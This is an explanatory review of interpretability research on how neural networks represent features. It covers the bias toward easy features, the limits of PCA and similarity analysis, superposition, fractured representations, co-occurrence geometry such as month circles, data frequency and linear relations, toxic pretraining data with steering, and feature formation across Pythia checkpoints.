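Another experiment tested the effect of a feature's frequency. The networks learned two easy and two hard features. One of each kind was present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, though the networks output all four without error. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features in effect receive more updates and so are learned earlier. But part of the difference may simply follow from how variance is calculated. A feature that is present in a share *p* of inputs and shifts the activations by a fixed distance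 contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) times the distance squared, and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. Word frequency has related effects in language models.

In transformers, the internal representations were also biased by an answer's position in the output. The models read a string of letters and output eight judgments about it, one after another, such as whether a certain sequence of letters was present. Across 128 datasets with the judgments in random order, earlier judgments generally explained more of the variance in the representations, measured just before the model produced each judgment. The number of possible answers also mattered in a task with English sentences, where a noun's identity explained far more variance than whether it was singular or plural.

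The preference for easy features has exceptions, so difficulty alone does not predict which feature a network will represent most strongly. Convolutional networks trained to name the color, texture and shape of an object in an image learned color fastest and represented it most strongly. Residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input as transformers do, represented shape most strongly even though they learned it most slowly. When the image contained three objects and each property had only two possible labels, the residual networks also represented color and texture more strongly than shape. In the original task, networks represented the hard feature slightly more strongly when trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training.

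Braun and colleagues had shown mathematically that many internal arrangements can produce the same outputs. In these experiments, ordinary training did reach different arrangements depending on what the network learned first, while its behavior on training and test inputs stayed much the same. Someone who saw only the finished network's answers therefore could not work out what it had learned first.

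### What standard analyses miss

Many common analyses treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction with most of the remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often plot only the first two components. In the network with one easy and one hard feature, such a plot shows two clean clusters that correspond to the easy feature, and the hard feature isn't visible. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network's accuracy remained perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature exceeded chance only when they kept at least four components. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into later components.

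Sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness, because they are trained to minimize squared reconstruction error. An autoencoder can leave out a feature that accounts for little of the variance and increase this error only slightly.

Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by measuring the distance between activation vectors for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlating the two lists of distances. The four inputs in the XOR table form six pairs. The distances in networks A and B have a correlation of −0.79, although both networks compute XOR. Each has a correlation of −0.32 with a third network whose two hidden units copy X and Y. By this measure, A and B are less similar to each other than to the third network, whose hidden layer does not compute XOR.

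Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looks very similar to one trained only on the easy task, and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Lampinen and colleagues later found that networks trained to compute the same sums modulo 2 could look less similar to each other than to networks computing only easy features. A high similarity score may therefore mean only that two networks share their easiest features, and a low score does not show that they compute different things.

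In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example. A system computing on encrypted data goes through the same steps as the ordinary computation, since decrypting its state after each step gives that step's ordinary result, but none of these steps can be seen in the encrypted states. Failing to find a feature in a system's activations therefore does not prove that the system doesn't use it.

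Interventions can confirm that a feature affects behavior, but researchers usually use regression, clustering or principal components to choose which features to intervene on, so they may never test the ones these methods missed. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm a second that contributes to the same behavior, making the first look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behavior as completely as possible, because any behavior the known features don't explain shows that something is missing. In their small network, this gap would be obvious because the dominant feature doesn't help explain one of the two outputs.

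Lampinen and colleagues also ask whether "bias" is the right word for this imbalance. The two features require different amounts of computation, so there is no obvious reason why a network should represent them equally. But the imbalance is a property of the network rather than a measurement error, because it affects what a new classifier learns from the network's activations. When they trained one using a label that both features predicted equally well, it relied mostly on the easy feature if both were highly predictive. They answer that the imbalance, whatever one calls it, leads to biased conclusions about the system. On that view, "bias" describes the researcher's inference better than it describes the network, which did everything its training required.

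### More features than room

The network in these experiments had enough units for both of its features. A well-known small model from 2022 asks what happens when there are too few. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a network to compress a list of features into a smaller number of hidden units and then recover it:

*h* = *Wx*, *x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Each entry of *x* is the value of one feature, which is zero when the feature is absent. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Sparsity is how often a feature is absent, and importance is the weight *I*ᵢ of that feature's error in the loss, Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)².

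The tradeoff appears even in a network with two features and one hidden unit. Suppose each feature has the value 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, feature 1 has importance 1, feature 2 has importance *I*, and, for simplicity, *b* is zero. The network can store only feature 1, which gives a loss of *I* whenever feature 2 is present, or *Ip* on average. Alternatively, it can store both in opposite directions, with *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, so that a positive *h* means feature 1 and a negative *h* means feature 2. This works unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the network recovers neither. The average loss is then (1 + *I*)*p*².

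| Probability of each feature | Importance of feature 2 | Loss if the unit stores only feature 1 | Loss if both share the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0026 |

Sharing a unit is better when *p* is less than *I*/(1 + *I*), meaning that the features rarely occur together and the less important one matters enough to justify occasionally confusing the two.

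Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks with five features and two hidden units. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

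Storing more features than there are dimensions always creates interference. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, use a general lower bound for it. For *r* directions in *d* dimensions, with *r* greater than *d*, the average squared cosine between two different directions is at least

(*r* − *d*) / (*d*(*r* − 1)).

For five directions in two dimensions, the lowest possible value of this kind of interference is 0.375, which a regular pentagon achieves.

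The toy model made the idea of superposition precise and explained why a single neuron might respond to unrelated inputs. But Elhage and colleagues chose the number of features, how sparse they were, and to have fewer units than features. The model shows that gradient descent can produce superposition under these conditions, but not whether language models meet them. Some researchers now argue that the field misdiagnosed superposition in real models.

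### Two networks that draw the same picture

Kumar and colleagues looked for a different kind of disorder in their two skull-drawing networks, one bred on Picbreeder and the other trained by gradient descent. They call a representation fractured when separate pieces do the same job in different contexts, which they compare to code with the same function copied into many files. They call it entangled when pieces with unrelated jobs interfere with each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent regularities separate.

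The skull is nearly symmetric, so symmetry is an obvious regularity to look for in the networks. Kumar and colleagues first converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that performs the same calculation. They then trained a second network with the same layout on the picture, starting from random weights. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct activation patterns. The trained network has far more, and symmetry does not appear until the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, whereas in the trained network it distorted the skull without any recognizable meaning.

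A rotation can hide a network's structure without removing it, so Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was just as orderly when viewed along other directions. They repeated the comparison using principal components, and then changed the weights along random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disorganized and the evolved one still produced meaningful variations, which makes a simple rotation an unlikely explanation for the difference.

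The cause is harder to identify, because Picbreeder differs from ordinary training in several ways at once. People chose which images survived, they had no fixed target, and the networks started small and grew. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembled a skull, so later generations could build on it. Kumar and colleagues regard the order in which these features appeared as a key factor, which fits the path dependence in the experiments with easy and hard features. An earlier result suggests that gradient descent is not the only cause. When Woolley and Stanley (2011) gave the same kind of evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder images as fixed targets, it produced larger networks than the ones that originally made those images.

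*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) later replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with vision-language models, which take both images and text. One of the resulting networks drew a cruder skull. The network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but no single weight controlled a feature such as the opening of the mouth or eyes. One network is only weak evidence that the open-ended search matters more than human taste.

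Do and colleagues kept gradient descent but changed the network's shape. When they preserved the evolved wiring and retrained the weights, some hidden units became symmetric. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer. In one case, this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left more regular patterns. Three standard methods of removing weights did not produce this effect with the same number of weights left, so which connections remain seems to matter more than how many. Depth also mattered, and the best depth differed from picture to picture.

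To score each network, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights for which it did. Any network whose output is hard to disturb will score well, so a high score is only indirect evidence of cleanly separated parts. They also argue, by bounding the number of possible arrangements, that the share of solutions that are orderly shrinks toward zero as networks get wider. If so, larger models would tend to be more fractured, but the number of solutions of each kind doesn't determine which ones gradient descent reaches.

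The most direct test changed what training rewards. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a team that includes two of the researchers behind the skull comparison, again found fractured representations when they trained a network on a Picbreeder butterfly in the usual way. They then trained a small autoencoder alongside the network to compress its activations, and added the compression error to the loss:

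loss = task error + λ × compression error.

The network now had to draw the butterfly using activations simple enough for the autoencoder to reconstruct. Its patterns became more symmetric, though not from every random starting point, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One version also contained many near-copies of the same regular pattern. The original definition of a fractured representation includes needless copies, so this network was more regular but not fully unified.

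Because judging symmetry by eye is subjective, Sheppard and colleagues added a quantitative test. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. Such networks fit their training problems quickly but often solve new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. Adding the compression penalty to the network's attention patterns cut the median to 8,000 steps.

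Some of the benefit did not depend on learned regularities. In two of the four versions, an autoencoder with fixed random weights also cut the time by more than half, probably because any tight bottleneck discourages the network from handling each problem separately. Without weight decay, one version of the penalty left seven of eight runs unable to solve new problems at all. Still, the original comparison had left open whether gradient descent could reach orderly representations of such pictures, and these experiments show that it can get closer to them when the loss rewards order, which ordinary losses do not.

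### From small networks to large ones

A small network whose features are known can show that an analysis method misses features. If principal component analysis hides one of two features in such a network, a clean plot from a model with thousands of features cannot prove that the model has no others. Small networks also allow experiments that nobody can run on a language model, such as teaching the network one feature perfectly before training it on any other.

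The measurements are harder to apply to language models. Lampinen and colleagues could divide the variance between their features because they had made the features independent. In ordinary text, "is a month" and "is capitalized" often occur together, so they would explain some of the same variance. The correction for hard features needs a label for every pattern of relevant inputs, or 16 labels for four inputs but over a billion for 30. Lampinen and colleagues add that their networks were small and learned fixed classifications, while a language model can change how it represents a word depending on the context. They found larger gaps in deeper networks, and they cite work by Fel and colleagues on larger image classifiers that also learned simple features earlier and relied on them more. But residual connections and dropout could reverse the preference even in small networks, so nobody can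 predict its direction in a large model from these results.

Evidence about fractured representations in language models is mixed and mostly indirect. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 (2020) correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. This suggests that it used separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, either because it had a single mechanism or because it had more heuristics covering more cases. As the skull example shows, we cannot tell which from the answers alone.

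Sheppard and colleagues cite more recent evidence on both sides. GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not alter its meaning, which would fit fractured representations. Yet language models also arrange days of the week, colors and counts along smooth, regular curves. They suggest that models may form orderly representations of subjects that are common in the training data and fractured ones of subjects that are rare. If so, how a model represents weekdays would be little guide to how the same model represents an obscure branch of chemistry.

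## Predicting representations from the statistics of the training text

Counts of which words appear near each other are enough to predict some of the shapes in a language model's representations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) use such counts to explain why models place the months of the year around a circle and historical years along a curved line.

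### From word counts to a circle

The theory is about word embeddings, simple models such as word2vec that give each word one fixed vector. These models learn only from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear close together (in this study, within 16 words). Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* co-occur, and let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be their separate frequencies. The important quantity is

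*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ),

which is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and positive when they do so more often. Training moves the word vectors until their dot products are as close as possible to the entries of *M*.

The resulting vectors follow from the eigenvectors of *M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by *M*, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue's size. An embedding with *d* dimensions keeps the *d* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

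The entry of *M* for a pair of months, their score, depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January and March have about the same score as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving every month forward by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged.

Any table with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as eigenvectors. Multiplying the table by a list of values replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all the values, with weights that depend only on the distance between months. In a cosine wave, the values *t* months before and *t* months after any given month add up to a fixed multiple of that month's own value, because cos(θ − φ) + cos(θ + φ) = 2 cos φ cos θ. The result is therefore the same wave multiplied by a constant.

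With four seasons, the calculation is small enough to do by hand. Suppose a season has a score of 3 with itself, 2 with each neighboring season and 1 with the opposite one. The row for winter is then 3, 2, 1, 2, and the table of these scores has four eigenvectors.

| Wave | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
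| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The constant wave gives every season the same coordinate, and the alternating wave contributes nothing because its eigenvalue is zero. The other two waves put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), the corners of a square. The constant wave adds 2 to every dot product, so the dot product is 2 for winter and spring and 1 for winter and summer, as in the original scores.

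With twelve months there are more waves, and the slow ones have larger eigenvalues than the fast ones because co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval between months. The leading pair therefore completes one cycle per year and places the months on a circle, and the next pair bends the circle into a saddle. Years do not wrap around, so their leading waves trace an open curve, and faster waves add ripples to it. The theory also explains why linear probes can read dates and locations from a model. A weighted sum of a few waves approximates a straight line, and each further wave improves the approximation.

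Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings trained on 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia and with the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which they prompted with phrases such as "The month of the year is January". The predicted shapes matched both well. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves, though usually not their absolute scale. For US states, where the symmetry is only approximate, the leading directions varied slowly across the map, as expected.

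Some of the deviations have identifiable causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. In the Wikipedia embeddings, "May" is out of place because it is also a verb. Gemma also misplaced "May" when given only the word, but with the full prompt, its representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer. The theory does not cover this change, because a fixed word vector cannot adjust to context.

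*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the same reasoning to categories. Words that are close together in WordNet, a database that records facts such as "an owl is a bird", co-occur more often than distant ones. If the scores depend only on distance in a tree of such facts, the leading eigenvectors split the broad branches first and the finer ones later. In a small tree of organisms, one axis separated animals from plants, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. The pattern appeared in word embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. Nava and Wyart conclude that a model can have this layout without any special mechanism for categories.

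### Why the circle survives without direct evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often months appear together. They set every month-month entry in the Wikipedia matrix to zero, which removes the information from every sentence that mentions two months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the correct order. The researchers did not retrain a language model on text without those sentences.

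The circle remains because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In the example with four seasons, suppose all the scores between seasons are zero, but each season scores 3 with its own word ("snow", "blossom", "beach" or "harvest"), 2 with the words for the two neighboring seasons, and 1 with the word for the opposite season. Suppose also that these four words have the same pattern of scores among themselves. The leading sine and cosine waves now cover all eight words, with an eigenvalue of about 3.2. They still place the seasons at the corners of a square, about 62% as wide as the one formed by the other four words.

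In the real data, ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, but the deletion always affects the same 144 entries, so its effect shrinks as the vocabulary grows. Recovery also depends on compression, because embeddings with as many dimensions as words could also reproduce the zeros left by the deletion.

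In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that compression also matters in a nonlinear network. They used the same kind of autoencoder as the toy model of superposition, but replaced its artificial features with 10,000 common words from Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage. With 1,000 hidden units, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay in the direction of "December". Overlap between features was a source of error in the original toy model, but it helped here because a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas.

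As the hidden layer grew, the directions representing the months became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared, though Roman numerals were still in order at that size. Clusters of words with related meanings were distinct with 200 hidden units and weaker with 800, but became distinct again at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The training text was the same every time, so its statistics alone did not determine whether these shapes appeared.

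### How often a fact appears

Facts such as "the capital of France is Paris" link particular pairs of words. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, investigated which relations of this kind a model represents linearly. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let *s* be the activation vector for the subject, Miles Davis, at a middle layer, and let *o* be the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute a complicated nonlinear function, but near a given subject a linear function can approximate it, much as a tangent approximates a curve. They averaged the slopes and offsets from eight examples to get a single map for the whole relation:

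*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*.

The matrix *W* is the average slope, *b* is the average offset, and β is a correction chosen for each relation because the average slope tends to be too small.

The researchers tested the map by using it to edit the subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. The share of successful edits is the map's causality score. A high score means that one linear map works for most subjects in the relation and that changing the vector changes the answer.

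The researchers counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text of the OLMo language models, whose developers have published both the text and its order. Across 24 relations, the average count had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. The causality score was generally above 0.9 once a relation's average count was high enough.

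| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J 6B | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

The thresholds held at every OLMo checkpoint tested. Very common relations already had a good linear map after 41 billion of about 2 trillion training tokens. The smallest model needed the most examples, but three models are too few to establish that size affects the number needed.

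Conversely, Merullo and colleagues used how well the linear map worked to estimate how often a word appeared in the training text. This would be useful for models whose developers release the weights but not the data. They trained a regression model on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. Counting estimates within a factor of ten as correct, it was correct for 65% of objects, compared with 42% when the regression used only the model's probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average. From GPT-J to OLMo, the figures were 49%, 41% and 41%. Individual estimates could be far off. The regression estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, while the true count was 27,094.

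This evidence is correlational, because Merullo and colleagues did not change any training text. Countries and their largest cities differ from stars and their constellations in more than frequency. For example, they may appear in more uniform sentences or follow a simpler rule. The early checkpoints make it unlikely that the length of training alone explains the result. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would have to train copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often the pairs appear. Lampinen and colleagues did set the frequencies for their small networks and found that rare features explained less of the variance, but that is a different measure from linearity.

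A model can also recall a fact without representing the relation linearly. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score was only 44%. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times in the training text.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the training text. Developers often remove toxic material before pre-training. Li and colleagues suspected that this could leave a model with a poor representation of toxicity, which would make toxic output harder to suppress later.

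Their hypothesis depends on how much a feature overlaps with others. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*.

The absolute cosine similarity between the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6, so steering five units along one also moves the activations three units along the other. Opposite directions count as fully entangled because steering toward one feature steers away from the other.

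They first measured entanglement in a tiny transformer with 12 features and a residual stream only four numbers wide, so some features had to overlap. Four of the features came from a source that they made rarer than the others. When this source supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As it supplied more, their entanglement fell toward the others' average of about 0.8.

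For the main experiment, they trained versions of OLMo 1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for toxic content. The toxic share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each level. They then trained probes on each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. With 25% toxic data, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average than with none, and more heads reached high accuracy. This is evidence that toxicity became easier to decode, but they did not measure entanglement in these models, so it doesn't establish that toxicity overlapped less with other features.

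The effect on steering was much larger. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model wrote, and had an automatic classifier score the output from 0 to 100. They also measured the model's loss on ordinary web text to see how much the steering damaged the model.

| Pre-training text | Steering | Toxicity | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
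| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering, and it lost much less of its general ability. Strong steering almost eliminated toxic output but raised the loss considerably.

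Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% toxic data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. Direct preference optimization showed a similar pattern: toxicity fell from 38.9 with clean data to 27.5 at 10% and 26.9 at 15%, then rose to 29.3 at 20%. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell only from 39.3 to 37.6 at 10%. The best share of toxic data depends on the method used afterward, and Li and colleagues expect it to differ for other models too.

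The experiment controlled the training text, so it is much better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be. It is less clear which difference in the text caused the effect. The amount of clean text stayed constant, so models with more toxic data also trained on more text overall, with totals ranging from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. 4chan posts are also informal and conversational, which might have an effect apart from their toxicity. Adding the same amount of harmless forum text instead would help to separate these explanations. The experiment also did not test whether steering worked better because the probes were more accurate.

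### The same text, different representations

Language models tend to represent the numbers from 0 to 999 with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the text, the architecture and the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) one at a time, and measured how the models represented numbers. They found these patterns in every language model they examined, in classical word embeddings, and even in a list of how often each number appears in the training text.

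A linear probe may not be able to use a repeating pattern in a model's representations. Suppose a model represents each number with a single activation. In one version, even numbers get 0 and odd numbers get 1. In another, the numbers from 0 to 7 get 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. In both versions, the activations for odd numbers are on average 1 higher than those for even numbers, so the pattern of period 2 is equally strong. But in the second version, the even numbers have activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the odd numbers have 1, 2, 3 and 4, so no threshold separates even from odd.

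To find out when the pattern becomes usable, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and probed the models' number vectors for the last digit. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training setup | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer with the Muon optimizer | 85.4 |
| Same, with at most one number per passage | 45.0 |
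| Same, with each passage's numbers taken from another passage | 28.8 |
| Same, with numbers redrawn at random at their usual frequencies | about 0 |
| Transformer with the AdamW optimizer, original text | 72.1 |
| LSTM with AdamW, original text | about 0 |

The first four rows support the co-occurrence account with an experiment on the training text. The frequency of each number was enough to produce the repeating pattern, but the last digit became readable only when the training text included numbers in meaningful contexts. The last two rows show the limits of that account. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, learned nothing usable about the last digit from the same text as the transformer until Fu and colleagues added residual connections like those in a transformer.

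The training task can also create a circle without any correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers co-occurred more often than any others. The network still arranged them in a circle, because it used their sines and cosines to compute the answer. Another network learned to give the compass direction from one US city to another, and formed a map of the country. When the researchers kept only the directions in its representations that encoded the cities' coordinates, the network was still 93% accurate. When they removed those directions, its accuracy fell to 22%. A circle of months in a language model could in principle come from correlations in the text, the training task, or both.

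Co-occurrence may not explain why a network adopts a particular shape, even when it predicts that shape correctly. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and other networks to memorize which points in a graph are directly connected. Points on the same path ended up with similar vectors, even if they had never appeared together in training. The networks could instead have given every point a random vector and stored the connections in a lookup table.

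Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several explanations for why the networks learned an organized layout instead of a lookup table. The layout appeared even when the networks only memorized single connections, so it did not depend on a task that involved whole paths. The networks also had room for a lookup table, because they could learn one when the researchers froze the vectors at random values. The lookup table was easier to find on a small graph, where gradient descent reached it in two steps and took about 100 to reach the organized layout. The layout also appeared in wide networks without weight decay or dropout, whereas in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder a wider hidden layer made the circle of months disappear. In a simplified model with two layers, Noroozizadeh and colleagues traced the layout to the leading eigenvectors of the table of connections, which ordinary training favored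 without added pressure. For transformers, the cause is still unknown.

Word counts also average over every context in which a word appears, while a transformer's attention depends on the particular text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much this matters by calculating the average attention from each word to every other word across a corpus. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen3 14B, these averages predicted how a word's average vector changes from layer to layer better than co-occurrence counts did. They then replaced the attention in Pythia models with the averages. Early in training, this left the loss on real text unchanged in models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The losses of the original and modified models began to differ around the time the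 models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the same text, and the gap then widened.

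## Following representations through the checkpoints of pre-training

Researchers can use text statistics to predict some of the shapes in a finished model's representations, but not when those shapes form. To find out when, they need checkpoints saved throughout one model's training. They most often use the Pythia models, whose developers released 154 checkpoints for each size, from the random starting weights (step 0) to the end of training (step 143,000). A step is one update of the weights, and each Pythia step used about 2 million tokens.

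The main difficulty is recognizing the same feature at two checkpoints, because its direction can rotate as the weights change. Researchers can train a separate sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint and match latents that are active on the same tokens. Alternatively, they can train one crosscoder on all the checkpoints and track the length of each latent's decoder vector, which indicates how strongly the latent contributes at each checkpoint. If the length is 0 at step 512, 0.4 at step 1,000 and 1 at step 5,000, the feature that the latent represents began to form between steps 512 and 1,000.

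### When latents appear

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. They compared the length of a latent's decoder vector at each checkpoint with the error of a linear probe trained to detect when that latent was active. Longer vectors tended to have lower probe error, with an average correlation of −0.87.

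Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed at step 0, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. This fits the finding by Heap and colleagues that a random network already gives each word a consistent vector. The others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Some of these appeared abruptly and others grew slowly, but most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Also around step 1,000, the latents' directions became almost perpendicular to their earlier ones, then rotated more slowly. The timing was similar in two copies of Pythia 160M with different random starting weights, and in a version of GPT-2.

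The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of these latents exist. Ge and colleagues found that in these early steps the model was mostly learning how often each token occurs and which token tends to follow which. Its loss came close to the lowest value possible using these statistics alone. They therefore divide pre-training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

More complex latents tended to reach full strength later. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 latents from 1 to 5, the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of peak strength, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Latents identified with fixed rules showed a clearer order. In Pythia 6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction latents, which recognize a repeated sequence and help to continue it, mostly appeared between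 steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the known mechanism for induction, which uses information about preceding tokens.

To estimate how much each latent helps the model choose the correct verb, Ge and colleagues compared pairs of sentences such as "The teachers near the desk" and "The teacher near the desk". They multiplied the difference in a latent's activation between the two sentences by the change in the model's preference for the correct verb per unit of activation. If the activation differs by 2 and the preference changes by 0.3 per unit, the latent's estimated contribution is 0.6. Latents for plural nouns appeared first in training. Latents that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase, appeared later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different points. Removing a few dozen of the top latents disrupted subject-verb agreement,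 while removing random ones had far less effect.

Some features seem to appear or disappear during training only because of how the crosscoder's dictionary divides concepts among latents. In the largest crosscoder, three latents responded to long repeated passages, each during a different period of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept into more latents, so a feature that persisted throughout can look like several short-lived ones. Ge and colleagues found that such splitting was rare and mostly limited to latents that are active very often.

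Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints instead. They found about 50 long-lasting latents in each of two models, Pythia 160M and 410M. By step 1,000, 73% of these latents existed in the smaller model and 59% in the larger. The tokens that activated them had largely settled by then, but their directions, and therefore their effect on the output, had not. Replacing the smaller model's final directions with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the latents completely (0.90).

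### Which latents a task depends on

A long decoder vector shows that a latent is present, but not that a particular task depends on it. So Bayazit and colleagues also tracked each latent's indirect effect, which is how much ablating it weakens the model's preference for the correct verb. They studied three models with about a billion parameters each and chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed sharply. Pythia 1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. They trained one crosscoder on its checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

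If IE₁, IE₂ and IE₃ are a latent's indirect effects at the three checkpoints, its Relative Indirect Effect at checkpoint *c* is

RelIE(*c*) = |IE*c*| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|).

For instance, effects of 0.1, 3.4 and 1.5 add up to 5 and give shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. These are the shares of a real latent in Pythia 1B that responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students". Its effect was almost zero at 1 billion tokens, strong at 4 billion, and less than half as strong by the end of training. Other latents gained or lost importance at different times.

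| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
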